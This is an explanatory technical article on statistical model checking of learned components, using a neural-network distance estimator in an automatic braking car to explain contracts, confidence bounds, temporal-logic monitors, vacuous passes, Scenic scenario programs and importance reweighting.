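# Statistical model checking of learned components against their contracts

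## Contracts, simulated runs and what statistical model checking estimates

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a system behaves as its specification requires. An engineer simulates the system many times under randomly drawn conditions, checks each simulation against the specification, and infers the probability from the share that passed. The result comes with a stated chance that the inference is wrong. The method grew out of model checking, in which a program searches every reachable state of a system's mathematical model for a violation of the specification. Computer scientists developed the statistical variant in the early 2000s, largely for systems too big to search this way.

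Statistical model checking is now also used on learned components, meaning parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. An engineer can tell little from the weights of a large neural network about how it will respond to the next camera image, but anyone with the network and a simulator can run them together and look at the results.

### A braking system and its contract

In a car that brakes by itself when the vehicle in front gets too close, a neural network estimates the distance in metres from each camera image, and a controller uses that estimate to decide whether to brake. The network is the learned component. Its contract pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour whenever the assumption holds. Here the assumption is that visibility is above a stated limit, and the guarantee is that the reported distance stays within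 2 m of the true distance for the whole run. The manufacturer will accept the network if the contract holds with at least the required probability, θ = 0.99.

The example is a simplified relative of one that Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, used to present a verification tool of that name. Their car takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned model behind it. The makers of the radar and the laser guarantee their accuracy under certain conditions, while the camera comes with no guarantee at all. (In the case study itself the camera was a stand-in that added a little random noise to the true distance, so the published figures describe no actual network.)

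Vin and colleagues also define the terms that the example needs. A run, or trace, is a finite sequence of states, one for each time step. To produce one, the tool draws a starting situation at random, computes the component's output, and passes that output to the simulator, which returns the next state. The tool repeats the last two steps until a stopping condition ends the run. A run satisfies the contract if the assumption implies the guarantee on that run. A run in thick fog therefore passes however badly the network performs, because the assumption fails there, and a test campaign made up mostly of such runs would produce a high pass rate even if the network performed badly.

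The satisfaction probability, p, is the probability that a run drawn in this way satisfies the contract. Once the stopping condition is fixed, p depends on the component, the simulator, and the input distribution that supplies the starting situations. The last two are easy to overlook, but p can differ widely even for the same network and contract. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) tested one neural driving policy on two road layouts in the simulator MetaDrive. The rule for both was that the car must not stay below a slow-speed threshold for more than three consecutive steps. The policy kept the rule in 67.5% of 1,000 runs on a straight road followed by an intersection, but in only 43.1% on a straight road followed by a roundabout and a curve.

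### The probability and the confidence

Suppose the engineer simulates 300 independent runs of the braking car and all of them satisfy the contract. If p were below 0.99, the chance of 300 passes would be less than 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The engineer can therefore report with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99.

The 0.99 is a lower bound on the probability that the network meets its contract in a simulated run, so on average at most one run in a hundred breaks it. The 95% is the confidence level, 1 − α, of the procedure that produced this bound. If the engineer repeated the whole exercise many times, with 300 fresh runs and a newly computed bound each time, the bound would be correct in at least 95% of the repetitions. In any single repetition the bound is either right or wrong, and the engineer cannot tell which.

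The confidence level and the bound on p can also be traded against each other. The same 300 passes support a weaker bound at a higher confidence, namely that p is at least 0.984 with 99% confidence. More runs allow a higher confidence or a bound closer to p, but p itself changes only if someone changes the network, the simulator or the distribution. It is therefore a mistake to read "95% confidence" as meaning that the network keeps its contract 95% of the time. In this example, that reading turns a claim of at most one failure in a hundred runs into a claim of five in a hundred.

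Statistical model checking has made this distinction from the start. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons called their verification "probabilistic in two senses": the property can be a statement about a probability, and the answer carries a chance of error. The imagined regulator in *ScenicProver* also separates the two, requiring the car to keep its distance in at least a certain percentage of cases, with a certain confidence.

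A stated confidence level is worth something only if the procedure really achieves it. A procedure is sound if its actual rate of correct results is at least the stated confidence level, whatever the true p happens to be. Vin and colleagues write the condition for a lower bound as

P(bound ≤ p) ≥ 1 − α,

where the randomness lies in the bound, because a different set of runs would have given a different one. The words "whatever the true p" matter a good deal. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, surveyed the existing tools and found that many rely on methods that err more often than they claim. Some of these methods reach the stated confidence only as an average over all possible values of p. That is little comfort to a manufacturer who has one network with one unknown p. The Wald interval, which most introductory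 textbooks teach, is among the unsound methods, and 300 passes without a failure show it at its worst: the formula returns an interval of zero width at p = 1, as though the engineer had proved that the network never fails.

### Proof, falsification and sampling

The most ambitious alternative to counting the braking network's passes is exhaustive model checking, which covers every possible execution. It either proves that no violation exists or produces one, and for a probabilistic model it can compute p without sampling. But it needs an explicit model of the whole system, and the number of states in such a model tends to grow rapidly with the system's size.

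Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, measured the effect on the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which neighbours around a table compete for shared forks. They compared PRISM, an exhaustive probabilistic model checker, with their own sampling tool. With three philosophers the model has 770 states, and PRISM took 0.4 seconds while sampling took 35. With 25 philosophers it has about 10²⁴ states, and PRISM took 2,470 seconds while sampling took 531. With 30 or more philosophers PRISM ran out of memory, but the sampling tool handled 100 in a little over two hours. The comparison somewhat favours sampling, because the property under test was that some hungry philosopher eventually eats *with probability one*, and the tool's estimate, accurate to within 0.01, was too coarse to distinguish a probability of one from 0.995.

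A camera network poses a worse obstacle than a large state count. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that analysts can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Six years later, Pomalapally and colleagues still describe classical verification as largely inapplicable to modern AI-based systems. Besides the network, a proof about the braking car would need a tractable mathematical description of roads, rain, other drivers and how they all appear as pixels.

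The second alternative is falsification, the deliberate search for a counterexample. The engineer defines a score that falls as a run comes closer to breaking the contract, here perhaps the margin left before the error reaches 2 m, and an optimiser adjusts the weather, traffic and lighting to lower it. This often finds failures much faster than drawing situations at random, and the failures are useful to whoever has to repair the network.

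A guided search does not give the probability of failure, however. The optimiser looks for bad situations, so the share of failures among its runs depends on how well it searches and has no fixed relation to how often such situations arise. Suppose it finds that the network misjudges a white lorry against a low sun by 5 m. The engineer now knows that the contract can fail, but not whether it fails in one run out of fifty or one out of fifty million. With θ at 0.99, the engineer needs to know that rate, because a component may occasionally break its contract and still be acceptable. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. Corso and colleagues observe that confidence in the system grows with further sampling when no failure turns up, but a guided search does not quantify that confidence.

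Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a system meets its contract, with a known chance of error, but lacks the completeness of a proof and the efficiency of a directed search. It requires only that someone can draw independent runs from the input distribution and decide whether each run met the contract. Each run is then a trial with two possible outcomes, and the inference uses only the number of trials and the number of passes, so the method remains practicable for a component whose internals nobody can analyse. A larger network makes each run slower to simulate but does not change the number of runs needed for a given precision and confidence. The guarantee covers only the simulated system, as Vin and colleagues say of their own tool, and does not establish how closely the simulator resembles the road.

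### Two questions, and the papers that first posed them

An engineer can use the same set of runs both to estimate p and to test whether p is at least θ. Verimag's *Statistical Model Checking*, a short introduction from a research laboratory in Grenoble, calls the first question quantitative and the second qualitative.

The answer to the first question is an estimate with a margin, for instance that p lies within 0.005 of 0.993, with 95% confidence. The margin, here 0.005, is the half-width, ε. The answer to the second question is a verdict, accept or reject. The test may reject a component it should have accepted, or accept one it should have rejected. The engineer sets a separate limit on the probability of each error, which is useful for a braking system, where wrongly accepting a component is much worse than wrongly rejecting one.

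The second question gets harder as p approaches θ. If the true p of the camera network were 0.8, a few dozen runs would usually be enough to reject it. If it were 0.9899, telling it apart from 0.99 would take an enormous number of runs, and the difference would rarely matter. Younes and Simmons therefore used an indifference region, a band around θ in which either verdict is acceptable. With a band from 0.985 to 0.995, the error limits apply only to components whose p lies outside it.

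If a lower bound like the one *ScenicProver* computes is at least 0.99, it answers the second question by showing, at the stated confidence, that p is at least 0.99. A lower bound below 0.99 leaves that question open. If one of the 300 runs had failed, for example, the observed pass rate would have been 99.7% and the 95% lower bound about 0.984. In that case, p could still be at least 0.99, and more runs might show that it is.

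Researchers took up the second question first. In 2002 Younes and Simmons were working on systems that change state at random times, many of them with dynamics too complex for the numerical methods then available. They treated the claim that p is at least θ as a statistical hypothesis and tested it on simulated runs. Their procedure draws runs one at a time until there is enough evidence to decide, so the number of runs isn't known in advance. Two years later Hérault and colleagues addressed the first question by estimating p itself to within a chosen ε. They noted as an advantage that the number of runs their method needs is known in advance.

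Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) extended the approach to black-box systems in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*. By "black-box" they meant a system that is already deployed, so that an analyst can collect recordings of it but cannot order new runs, rather than a system with an unreadable interior. Because the set of recordings is fixed, the analyst can no longer choose the error rates beforehand. Their algorithm instead reports a p-value (roughly, how likely evidence at least this strong would be if the verdict were wrong), and it may also return an inconclusive result.

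Younes, in *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems*, replied in 2005 that anyone who can simulate a system on demand is better off with the 2002 method, which gives full control over the chance of error. He also gave an example in which recordings lead to the wrong verdict. The property is that a certain event happens within 100 time units. Its true probability is about 0.63 and the required probability is 0.9, so the property should be rejected. But all 100 recordings stop before time 50, when the event has occurred in 39 of them and the other 61 are undecided. An analyst who drops the undecided recordings is left with 39 successes out of 39 and accepts the property, with a p-value of 0.016.

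The camera network is a black box only in the everyday sense that its weights are opaque. The engineer can simulate as many complete runs as the computing budget allows, and so can set the chance of error before the first run. An engineer who had only recordings from cars already on the road could not generate more runs, which is the situation Sen and colleagues described.

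## Turning a contract into a pass-or-fail result for each run

To count passes, the engineer needs a program that reads the record of a run and returns 1 if the run satisfies the contract and 0 if it does not. *Statistical Model Checking: An Overview* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) models each simulation as a random variable that takes the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the program assigns these values incorrectly, more runs will make the estimate more precise but will not correct the error.

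### Writing the contract as a formula

Engineers usually write contracts in temporal logic, whose formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of states. "Always φ" is true of a run if the condition φ holds at every step, and "eventually φ" is true if φ holds at one step or more. Suppose that each run of the braking car lasts 50 seconds, at ten camera images a second, and that the visibility limit is 100 m. The contract then reads:

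- Assumption A: always (visibility > 100 m)
- Guarantee G: always (|reported distance − true distance| ≤ 2 m)
- Contract: A ⇒ G

A program can evaluate this because the simulator records the visibility and the true distance at each of the 500 frames.

The last step of a finite run has no successor, so the logic needs a convention for evaluating conditions on the next state. Vin and colleagues give the example of a formula for a car that never slows down (always, speed ≤ next speed). If the logic treats any condition on a missing next state as false, this formula fails on every finite run, even one in which the car accelerates throughout. Under the more lenient convention, which treats such conditions as true, the last step passes automatically.

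People often get the formula wrong. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes an automatic check of 87 formulas from a study in which 20 people at a university and 10 from industry translated English requirements for cars. Five formulas were true of every run or of none, nine had a redundant part, and five had a part that didn't affect the result. One requirement was that the speed should go over 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. A participant wrote, in effect, "at some point in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, it stays over 100 for 20 seconds". Every run satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, which makes the formula true. If the speed is over 100 for all 30 seconds, the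 formula is true because the speed stays over 100 for the first 20.

A component tested against this formula would pass every time, and no statistical method could reveal the mistake. The checker finds only logical defects, so somebody still has to compare the formula with what the requirement was meant to say. Engineers also use language models to translate requirements into formulas, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that the models make errors and need accurate human supervision.

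### When the verdict is final

A monitor is a program that reads a run state by state and reports whether the formula is true, false or still undecided. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines the first two verdicts strictly. The monitor may report "true" only if every continuation consistent with its observations satisfies the formula, and "false" only if none does, so later states can never overturn either verdict. (Some monitors also return a number for how narrowly the run passed or failed, but counting passes does not require it.)

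Considered on its own, the guarantee is false as soon as one frame has an error of 3 m, but no number of good frames can prove it true while the run might continue. The reverse holds for "eventually the car stops", which one frame can prove true but none can prove false. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that any safety property ("never anything bad") that some run violates can be refuted by a finite stretch of behaviour, and that any "eventually" property that some run satisfies can be confirmed by one. For the cases in between, *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes the provisional verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false".

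The monitor must return a 1 or a 0 when a simulated run ends, so the length of the run affects p. Longer runs can only lower the pass rate of an "always" formula and can only raise that of an "eventually" formula. For example, a car that needs 12 seconds to stop fails "eventually the car stops" in a 10-second run but passes it in a 20-second run.

The usual remedy is to put time bounds into the formula and make every run long enough to cover them. Nested bounds add up, so checking that the car stops within 8 seconds whenever the vehicle ahead brakes in the first 40 seconds requires 48-second runs. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that doesn't need time bounds. However, the method applies to Markov chains, which are systems that jump between states with fixed probabilities, and the analyst must know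 the smallest of those probabilities, which nobody knows for a camera network in simulated traffic.

Mignogna, Mangeruca and colleagues (2013), in *SoS contract verification using statistical model checking*, built a complete method for getting from a contract to an estimate. It applies to systems of systems, which are large collections of systems that different organisations run independently. An engineer writes the contract in English-like patterns, and software translates it into time-bounded temporal logic. One of their formulas means that no ambulance in an emergency service runs out of fuel within t time units. A simulator then produces the runs, and a checker called PLASMA stops each one as soon as the verdict is final, to save computing time. Mignogna and colleagues limited the method to performance and non-critical requirements, partly because these need less statistical accuracy,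 and they gave no estimates from a case study.

Some runs may still end undecided, for instance because the simulator crashed. Dropping them can bias the result, as in Younes's example of recordings that stop too early. Vin and colleagues require only that the count of passes never exceeds the true number. Counting every undecided run as a failure meets that condition and keeps the lower bound on p valid, though the bound may be looser than necessary.

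Unlike the guarantee alone, the full contract A ⇒ G does not always let the monitor report a failure as soon as the error exceeds the limit. Suppose the network is wrong by 3 m at frame 50, and the weather has been clear until then. The monitor cannot yet report a failure, because fog at frame 400 would make the assumption false and turn the run into a pass. The engineer can rewrite the contract so that the error must stay within 2 m at each frame if visibility has been good up to that frame. The monitor can then report the failure at frame 50, regardless of later weather. This problem does not occur if the weather is fixed at the start of each run.

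### Passes from runs that break the assumption

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, gave an early definition of what it means to satisfy a contract with some probability. They had in mind a manufacturer that gives its component suppliers a contract and a probability distribution for some of the inputs that the component does not control. The component satisfies the contract "with level α" if the runs that meet the assumption and break the guarantee have a total probability of at most 1 − α. This α is a satisfaction probability, comparable to θ, and is unrelated to the α in the confidence level 1 − α.

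When some inputs have no probability distribution, a history of the random inputs counts as a success only if the component meets its guarantee for every possible value of the other inputs. A simulation run uses only one choice of values for those inputs, so the pass rate in simulation can be higher than the level under this definition.

Delahaye and Caillaud also rewrote every contract so that its guarantee becomes "G, or not A", and *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) does the same. The logic is reasonable, since a supplier should not answer for conditions that the contract excludes. In the words of *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021), "unsatisfied assumptions do not trigger an obligation to satisfy a guarantee". It is also why the braking car's runs in thick fog all pass. Such a pass is vacuous.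 The contract fails only when A holds and G does not, so

P(A ⇒ G) = 1 − P(A)(1 − P(G | A)),

where P(G | A) is the probability that the guarantee holds in a run that meets the assumption. Suppose visibility is above the limit in only a tenth of the runs, and the network keeps within 2 m in 90% of those. Then P(A) = 0.1, P(G | A) = 0.9, and the contract holds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The manufacturer's requirement is met by a network that fails in one clear-weather run out of ten. If P(A) were 0.01, a network that failed in *every* clear-weather run would also reach 0.99.

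Vacuous passes can also arise inside the guarantee. If a contract requires the car to brake within 10 seconds whenever the vehicle ahead does, a run in which the vehicle ahead never brakes satisfies the rule, even in perfect visibility. *Formal Requirement Elicitation* gives a way to find such runs. For each "if" in the formula, the monitor also checks whether the condition ever came true in the relevant period, and flags the run if it did not.

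The engineer can exclude vacuous passes by estimating P(G | A) from only the runs in which the assumption A held. The usual formulas still apply, but there are fewer runs to use. If P(A) = 0.1, about 30 of 300 simulations meet the assumption. If all 30 pass, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that P(G | A) is at least 0.905. To show that it is at least 0.99 with the same confidence, the engineer needs about 300 such runs, all passing, and so about 3,000 simulations.

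Simulating only runs that meet the assumption takes less computation. If the starting situation fixes the weather, the engineer can discard nine situations out of ten before simulating anything, and 300 simulations are enough again. If fog can form halfway through a run, the engineer has to simulate the run before discarding it. Setting the weather to sunny instead of discarding situations excludes the drizzle and low cloud in which visibility is still 150 m, so the result is no longer P(G | A) under the original distribution.

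P(G | A) alone does not show how much of the driving the contract covers, and a manufacturer could improve it by narrowing the assumption until only easy runs are left, so it is better to report P(A) as well. When the starting situation determines whether the assumption holds, estimating P(A) takes little computation, because 10,000 draws without any simulation give it to within about 0.006 when it is near 0.1. To have 95% confidence in both statements together, the engineer can make each at 97.5%, which raises the number of failure-free runs needed to show that P(G | A) is at least 0.99 from 299 to 368. Reporting both numbers also lets readers calculate P(A ⇒ G), which Delahaye and Caillaud's rules for combining contracts use. Readers given only P(A ⇒ G) could not recover the two numbers.

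### Frames, runs and hours

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, and frames from the same run are not independent. If the network is accurate in all 10,000 frames from twenty runs of the braking car, that counts as 20 passes, which give a 95% lower bound of 0.861. Counting each frame as a pass would wrongly raise the bound to 0.9997.

The second figure is the defensible one, because frames from the same run resemble each other. If the network misjudges a white lorry in one frame, it will probably misjudge it a tenth of a second later, and a run without any white lorry provides no evidence about them in any of its 500 frames. The loss can be calculated. If any two frames of a run have correlation ρ in whether they pass, N frames from runs of m frames each estimate the pass rate about as precisely as

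N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames would. With N = 10,000, m = 500 and ρ = 0.1, that is 196 frames. With ρ = 0.5 it is 40. An engineer rarely knows ρ in advance, and counting runs avoids the question, since correlation *within* a trial does no harm.

The runs must still be independent. An engineer can easily violate this requirement by cutting one long drive into 300 pieces, or by drawing a single random town and using it for every run when the town is supposed to vary.

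A contract can also be about frames rather than whole runs, for example that the error is within 2 m in 99.9% of frames. The engineer then computes the share of good frames in each run and treats that share as one observation. But the per-frame figure is a poor guide to how many runs have no bad frames. If bad frames occurred independently, only 61% of 500-frame runs would have none, whereas if they filled entire runs, 99.9% would have none. Delahaye and Caillaud considered scoring each run by its share of good states but rejected this because the scores of separate components do not combine. If two components each keep their guarantees in 90% of a run's states, both may keep them at the same time in as few as 80%.

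Regulators and customers often think in hours, and a per-run figure can make a component seem more reliable than it is. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a pass probability of 0.99 per 50-second run corresponds to 0.72 failures an hour, or one about every 83 minutes. Hampus and Nyberg, in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata*, give an example of a contract over operating time, in which the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be below 0.05. Testing this directly at 95% confidence requires 59 trials of 10,000 hours each without a failure, or 590,000 simulated hours. Shorter runs could replace these trials only if the failure rate is constant and the starting situations are typical of continuous operation.

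### Recorded images and the closed loop

The engineer could also test the network without simulating a car, by feeding it images from recorded drives and comparing its distance estimates with the true distances. This is called open-loop testing. It takes little computation, the images can be real, and the same recordings can be used to test every new version of the network. The recordings must include the true distances, measured by a more reliable instrument. Each drive still counts as only one trial, or less than one if many drives share the same driver and road.

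The main weakness of an open-loop test is that the network's answers don't affect the images that follow, as they do in the car. Suppose the network reports 21.5 m when the vehicle ahead is 20 m away. The error is within the contract's 2 m limit, but it makes the car brake slightly late. The next images then show the vehicle ahead from closer than any image in the recordings, because the human driver who made them braked in time. If the network is worse at short range, its error grows and may exceed 2 m. An open-loop test would never include those images, so its pass rate would be too high. The pass rate can also be too low, when a small error makes the car brake early and keeps it in situations that the network handles well.

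In a closed-loop test, as in the runs of Vin and colleagues, each new state depends on the component's last output. One simulation of the complete system provides evidence about the contracts of all its components. The satisfaction probability p refers to closed-loop runs, so an open-loop pass rate estimates a different quantity, however many recordings it is based on. That rate is still useful for rejecting poor networks early.

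Closing the loop does create one new way for a run to pass vacuously. Suppose the assumption also required the vehicle ahead to be at least 5 m away. If a bad network let the gap shrink to 4 m, the assumption would be broken and the run would count as a pass. An engineer can prevent this by restricting the assumption to things the component cannot influence, such as the weather. Delahaye and Caillaud's definition includes a similar restriction, allowing probability distributions only on inputs outside the component's control.

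## Scenario programs as the source of test situations

Before drawing 300 random runs of the braking car, the engineer has to specify what varies between them and with what probabilities. Choosing every value uniformly does not work. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scenic* that a uniform draw from all arrangements of a dozen cars produces cars that face sideways or occupy the same space. They designed the Scenic programming language to describe more sensible distributions. Each execution of a Scenic program makes random choices and produces one test situation, so the program defines an input distribution. Vin and colleagues built their verification tool on Scenic.

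### A program for the braking car

The program below generates situations for the braking car. Parts of it follow a tutorial for CARLA, a driving simulator.

```
 1  model scenic.domains.driving.model
 2  param weather = Discrete({'dry': 95, 'rain': 5})
 3  behavior DriveThenBrake():
 4      delay = Range(5, 40)
 5      do FollowLaneBehavior() for delay seconds
 6      while True:
 7          take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)
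 8  lead = new Car with behavior DriveThenBrake()
 9  ego = new Car following roadDirection from lead for Range(-40, -10),
10      with behavior AutomaticBraking()
11  require (distance to intersection) > 80
12  terminate after 50 seconds
```

Line 1 loads a library of roads, cars and common driving behaviours. Line 2 makes the weather dry with probability 0.95 and rainy with probability 0.05. Scenic passes the word "rain" to the simulator without interpreting it. Suppose this rain leaves visibility above the contract's limit of 100 m, so that the assumption holds in every run.

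Lines 3 to 7 describe the vehicle ahead, which follows its lane for 5 to 40 seconds and then brakes fully. Scenic draws the delay during the simulation. A behaviour can also read the simulation's state at every time step, so an author could make the vehicle ahead react to the braking car.

Line 8 creates that vehicle without giving it a position, so Scenic by default puts it at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. Lines 9 and 10 place the braking car 10 to 40 m behind it. `AutomaticBraking` stands for the network and its controller. Line 11 rules out starting positions within 80 m of an intersection, and line 12 ends the run after 50 seconds.

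### How requirements change the distribution

Scenic enforces line 11 by rejection. According to the *Scene Generation* page of its documentation, Scenic draws a complete scene, checks the requirements, and starts again if the scene violates one. This rescales the probabilities of the remaining scenes so that they total 1. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1, adding the requirement x > 0.5 makes it uniform between 0.5 and 1.

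In a road network the effect is less obvious. Suppose 60% of the road surface on the map is in towns and 40% in the country, and line 11 holds at 10% of the points in towns and 90% of those in the country. The share of test situations on country roads then rises from 40% to 86%, although nothing in the program refers to town or country.

Scenic also has soft requirements. Writing `require[0.2]` before a condition makes the tool enforce that condition in a fifth of the scenes, which guarantees only a minimum frequency. An author who wants rain in 20% of runs might use this in addition to line 2, but the result is 24%, because 5% of the remaining scenes are rainy anyway.

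A requirement can also cover the whole run. If an author adds `require always (distance from ego to lead) > 5`, perhaps to exclude implausible traffic, Scenic discards every simulation in which the gap closes to 5 m, including some in which the network misjudged the distance. Suppose the network breaks its contract in 1.5% of runs, and the gap closes to 5 m in half of these and in no others. The true p is 0.985, but among the remaining runs it is 0.992, so a network that should fail at θ = 0.99 passes. As with the contract's assumption, the engineer can avoid this by restricting requirements to things the component cannot influence, or by counting the rejected simulations as failures.

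Rejecting a scene before simulation rarely takes much computing time. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred draws per scene in all the reasonable scenarios they tried, which took a few seconds. Rejecting a simulation in its fortieth second wastes more time, because Scenic discards everything simulated up to that point.

### Combining scenarios

An author can define Scenic scenarios such as "parked car" or "jaywalker" separately and combine them into a longer one. The longer scenario can run them in a fixed order, pick one at random (`do choose`), or run them all in a random order (`do shuffle`). According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, `do choose` and `do shuffle` consider only scenarios whose preconditions hold at that moment, and Scenic rejects the simulation if there are none.

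The frequencies in the test can therefore differ from the weights in the program. In an example from Fremont and colleagues, the program chooses among a driver who runs a red light (weight 2), a jaywalker (weight 1) and a parked car (weight 1). A car cannot park on a road without a shoulder, so on such a road the probability of the red-light runner rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If half the roads had no shoulder, the red-light runner would appear in 58% of test situations.

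Scenic is the environment language of VerifAI, a toolkit that runs simulations and monitors them for violations of a specification. VerifAI's "active" samplers use the results of earlier simulations to steer later ones towards failures. One of them starts from the program author's distribution and gradually concentrates it on values that tend to make the system fail. This is falsification, and it does not sample from a fixed distribution, so an engineer who wants to estimate p has to leave these samplers switched off.

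### OpenSCENARIO fixes ranges

OpenSCENARIO DSL is an industry standard for describing traffic scenarios, meant for regulators and auditors as well as developers. An author can specify a vehicle's speed as a range, and a tool generates concrete scenarios with speeds in that range. ASAM (2026), which publishes the standard, states that the March 2026 version has no built-in distribution function for parameter values, so authors who want one have to connect external code.

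The omission follows from how the standard defines a scenario. In ASAM's *7.6 Semantics*, a chapter of version 2.0, a scenario is a set of acceptable runs, and any method of generating runs is valid if it stays within that set. A tool may produce a single run, a representative variety, or whichever runs reach a coverage goal fastest. The operator for alternatives, `one_of`, has no weights either.

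Two tools can therefore both comply with the standard and arrive at different values of p from the same file. One example in ASAM's *Annex C*, an appendix on adding distributions through external code, places a vehicle 12 to 50 m ahead. Suppose the network fails in a tenth of the runs that start below 16 m and in no others. A tool that draws the distance uniformly would find a p of about 0.989, while one that tests 12, 31 and 50 m equally often would find 0.967. Anyone who uses such a file for statistical model checking has to fix the probabilities as well and report them with the result. (The related standard OpenSCENARIO XML does include normal, log-normal and uniform distributions, which ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* lists.)

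### Where the probabilities come from

Scenic requires a program's author to choose a distribution but cannot check that it is a good one. A single program often combines distributions from several sources. For tests in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, Fremont and colleagues took car colours from real-world statistics but chose uniformly among 13 car models. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a dense-traffic program that draws the gap between cars from a particular distribution and chooses a location uniformly at random on any three-lane road in the city.

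Driving data are the best source for frequent events but a poor one for rare events. If something occurs once in 1,000 drives, a collection of 1,000 recorded drives has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a distribution that copies the recorded frequencies would then give it a probability of zero. The recordings also show how other drivers behaved around the car carrying the camera, and drivers may behave differently around a car that brakes by itself.

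Experts can add events that no recording contains, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. But an expert's estimate that this happens in one drive in ten thousand does not come from a sample, so it has no confidence interval. Experts also leave out events they do not think of.

Uniform defaults are convenient, and an author may use one without noticing. Line 8 of the program makes every square metre of road equally likely as a starting point. A stretch of country lane therefore appears as often as a stretch of motorway with the same area, even if the motorway carries a hundred times the traffic.

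All three sources can also miss dependences between conditions. The program draws the gap in line 9 independently of the weather, whereas real drivers may keep a longer distance in the rain. An author has to express this dependence through the parameters of a distribution or write separate scenarios for wet and dry roads, because Scenic allows branching on random values, such as "if it rains", only inside behaviours.

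### A verdict that depends on the rain

Suppose the network keeps its contract in 99.9% of dry runs and 95% of rainy ones. If a share r of the runs is rainy,

p = (1 − r) × 0.999 + r × 0.95 = 0.999 − 0.049r.

At θ = 0.99, the manufacturer accepts the network with 5% rain, where p is 0.9966, but rejects it with 20% rain, where p is 0.9892, even though the network and simulator are unchanged. The verdict changes at a rain share of about 18.4%.

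Running more simulations does not show which share is right. Suppose the engineer estimates it from 200 independent recorded drives, of which 30 were rainy. The estimate is 15%, but the 95% interval is about 10% to 20%, which includes shares that lead to either verdict. The confidence level of the bound on p does not cover this uncertainty, because the bound holds only for the assumed input distribution.

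Reporting the pass rates for dry and rainy runs separately lets readers in Bergen and Seville weight them by how often it rains in their own city. Scenic makes the pass rate in rain easy to estimate, since an author can write a program in which it always rains and generate as many runs from it as the budget allows.

### Re-using runs under a changed distribution

If the engineer has already simulated 20,000 runs with 5% rain and then learns that the true share is 20%, the old runs are still usable. Let s(x) be the probability that a run from starting situation x satisfies the contract. Under the new distribution,

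p_new = Σ P_new(x) s(x) = Σ P_old(x) × [P_new(x) / P_old(x)] × s(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the *old* distribution in which each run has the importance weight w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x). A rainy run has weight 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a dry run has weight 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84.

The weight does not involve the simulator. In Vin and colleagues' definition, the probability of a complete run is the probability of its starting situation multiplied by the probabilities of all the later steps. If only line 2 of the program changes, the probabilities of the later steps are the same under both distributions and cancel out of the ratio. If the engineer also changes the delay in line 4, the weight is also multiplied by the ratio of the two delay distributions. If a changed program rejects more or fewer scenes than before, both probabilities must be calculated after rejection.

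Suppose the 20,000 runs include 1,000 rainy runs with 50 failures and 19,000 dry runs with 19 failures. The weighted failure rate is (4 × 50 + 0.84 × 19) / 20,000 = 0.0108, which gives p = 0.9892, as before. The engineer could have weighted the passes instead, but the standard error would be about 0.005 rather than 0.0014, because the random number of rainy runs would affect the result much more.

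Even with weighted failures, the 20,000 old runs are about as informative as 5,300 new ones drawn with 20% rain, because most failures happen in the rain and the old runs contain little of it. Weighted trials can also take more than two values, so formulas based on pass and failure counts no longer give a valid confidence bound.

Re-weighting fails completely when the new distribution includes situations that the old one never produced. If no old run had snow, there is nothing to weight, and the estimate silently leaves snow out. It also breaks down when many things change at once. A common rule of thumb divides the number of runs by the average squared weight, which for the change from 5% to 20% rain is 1.47. If ten independent conditions each changed by that much, the divisor would be 1.47 to the power of ten, or about 48, and 10,000 runs would be worth roughly 200. (Engineers also skew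 a distribution on purpose, to see more rare failures, and correct for it with the same weights.)

### Estimating long scenarios from short ones

Importance weights also let testers run a car on short pieces of road and estimate how it would do on routes made up of them. In *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (2023), Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues split long simulations into shorter ones and combined the results. Their method handles only memoryless rules, such as "never closer than 5 m", which a program can check at each moment without knowing what happened earlier.

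Pomalapally and colleagues removed this restriction. One of their rules allows at most one near-stop in the whole drive, so a near-stop on the second piece of road is a violation only if there was already one on the first. Their method tracks the monitor's memory, which here is the number of near-stops so far. It estimates the probability of each memory state at the end of one piece of road and uses these probabilities as the starting point for the next.

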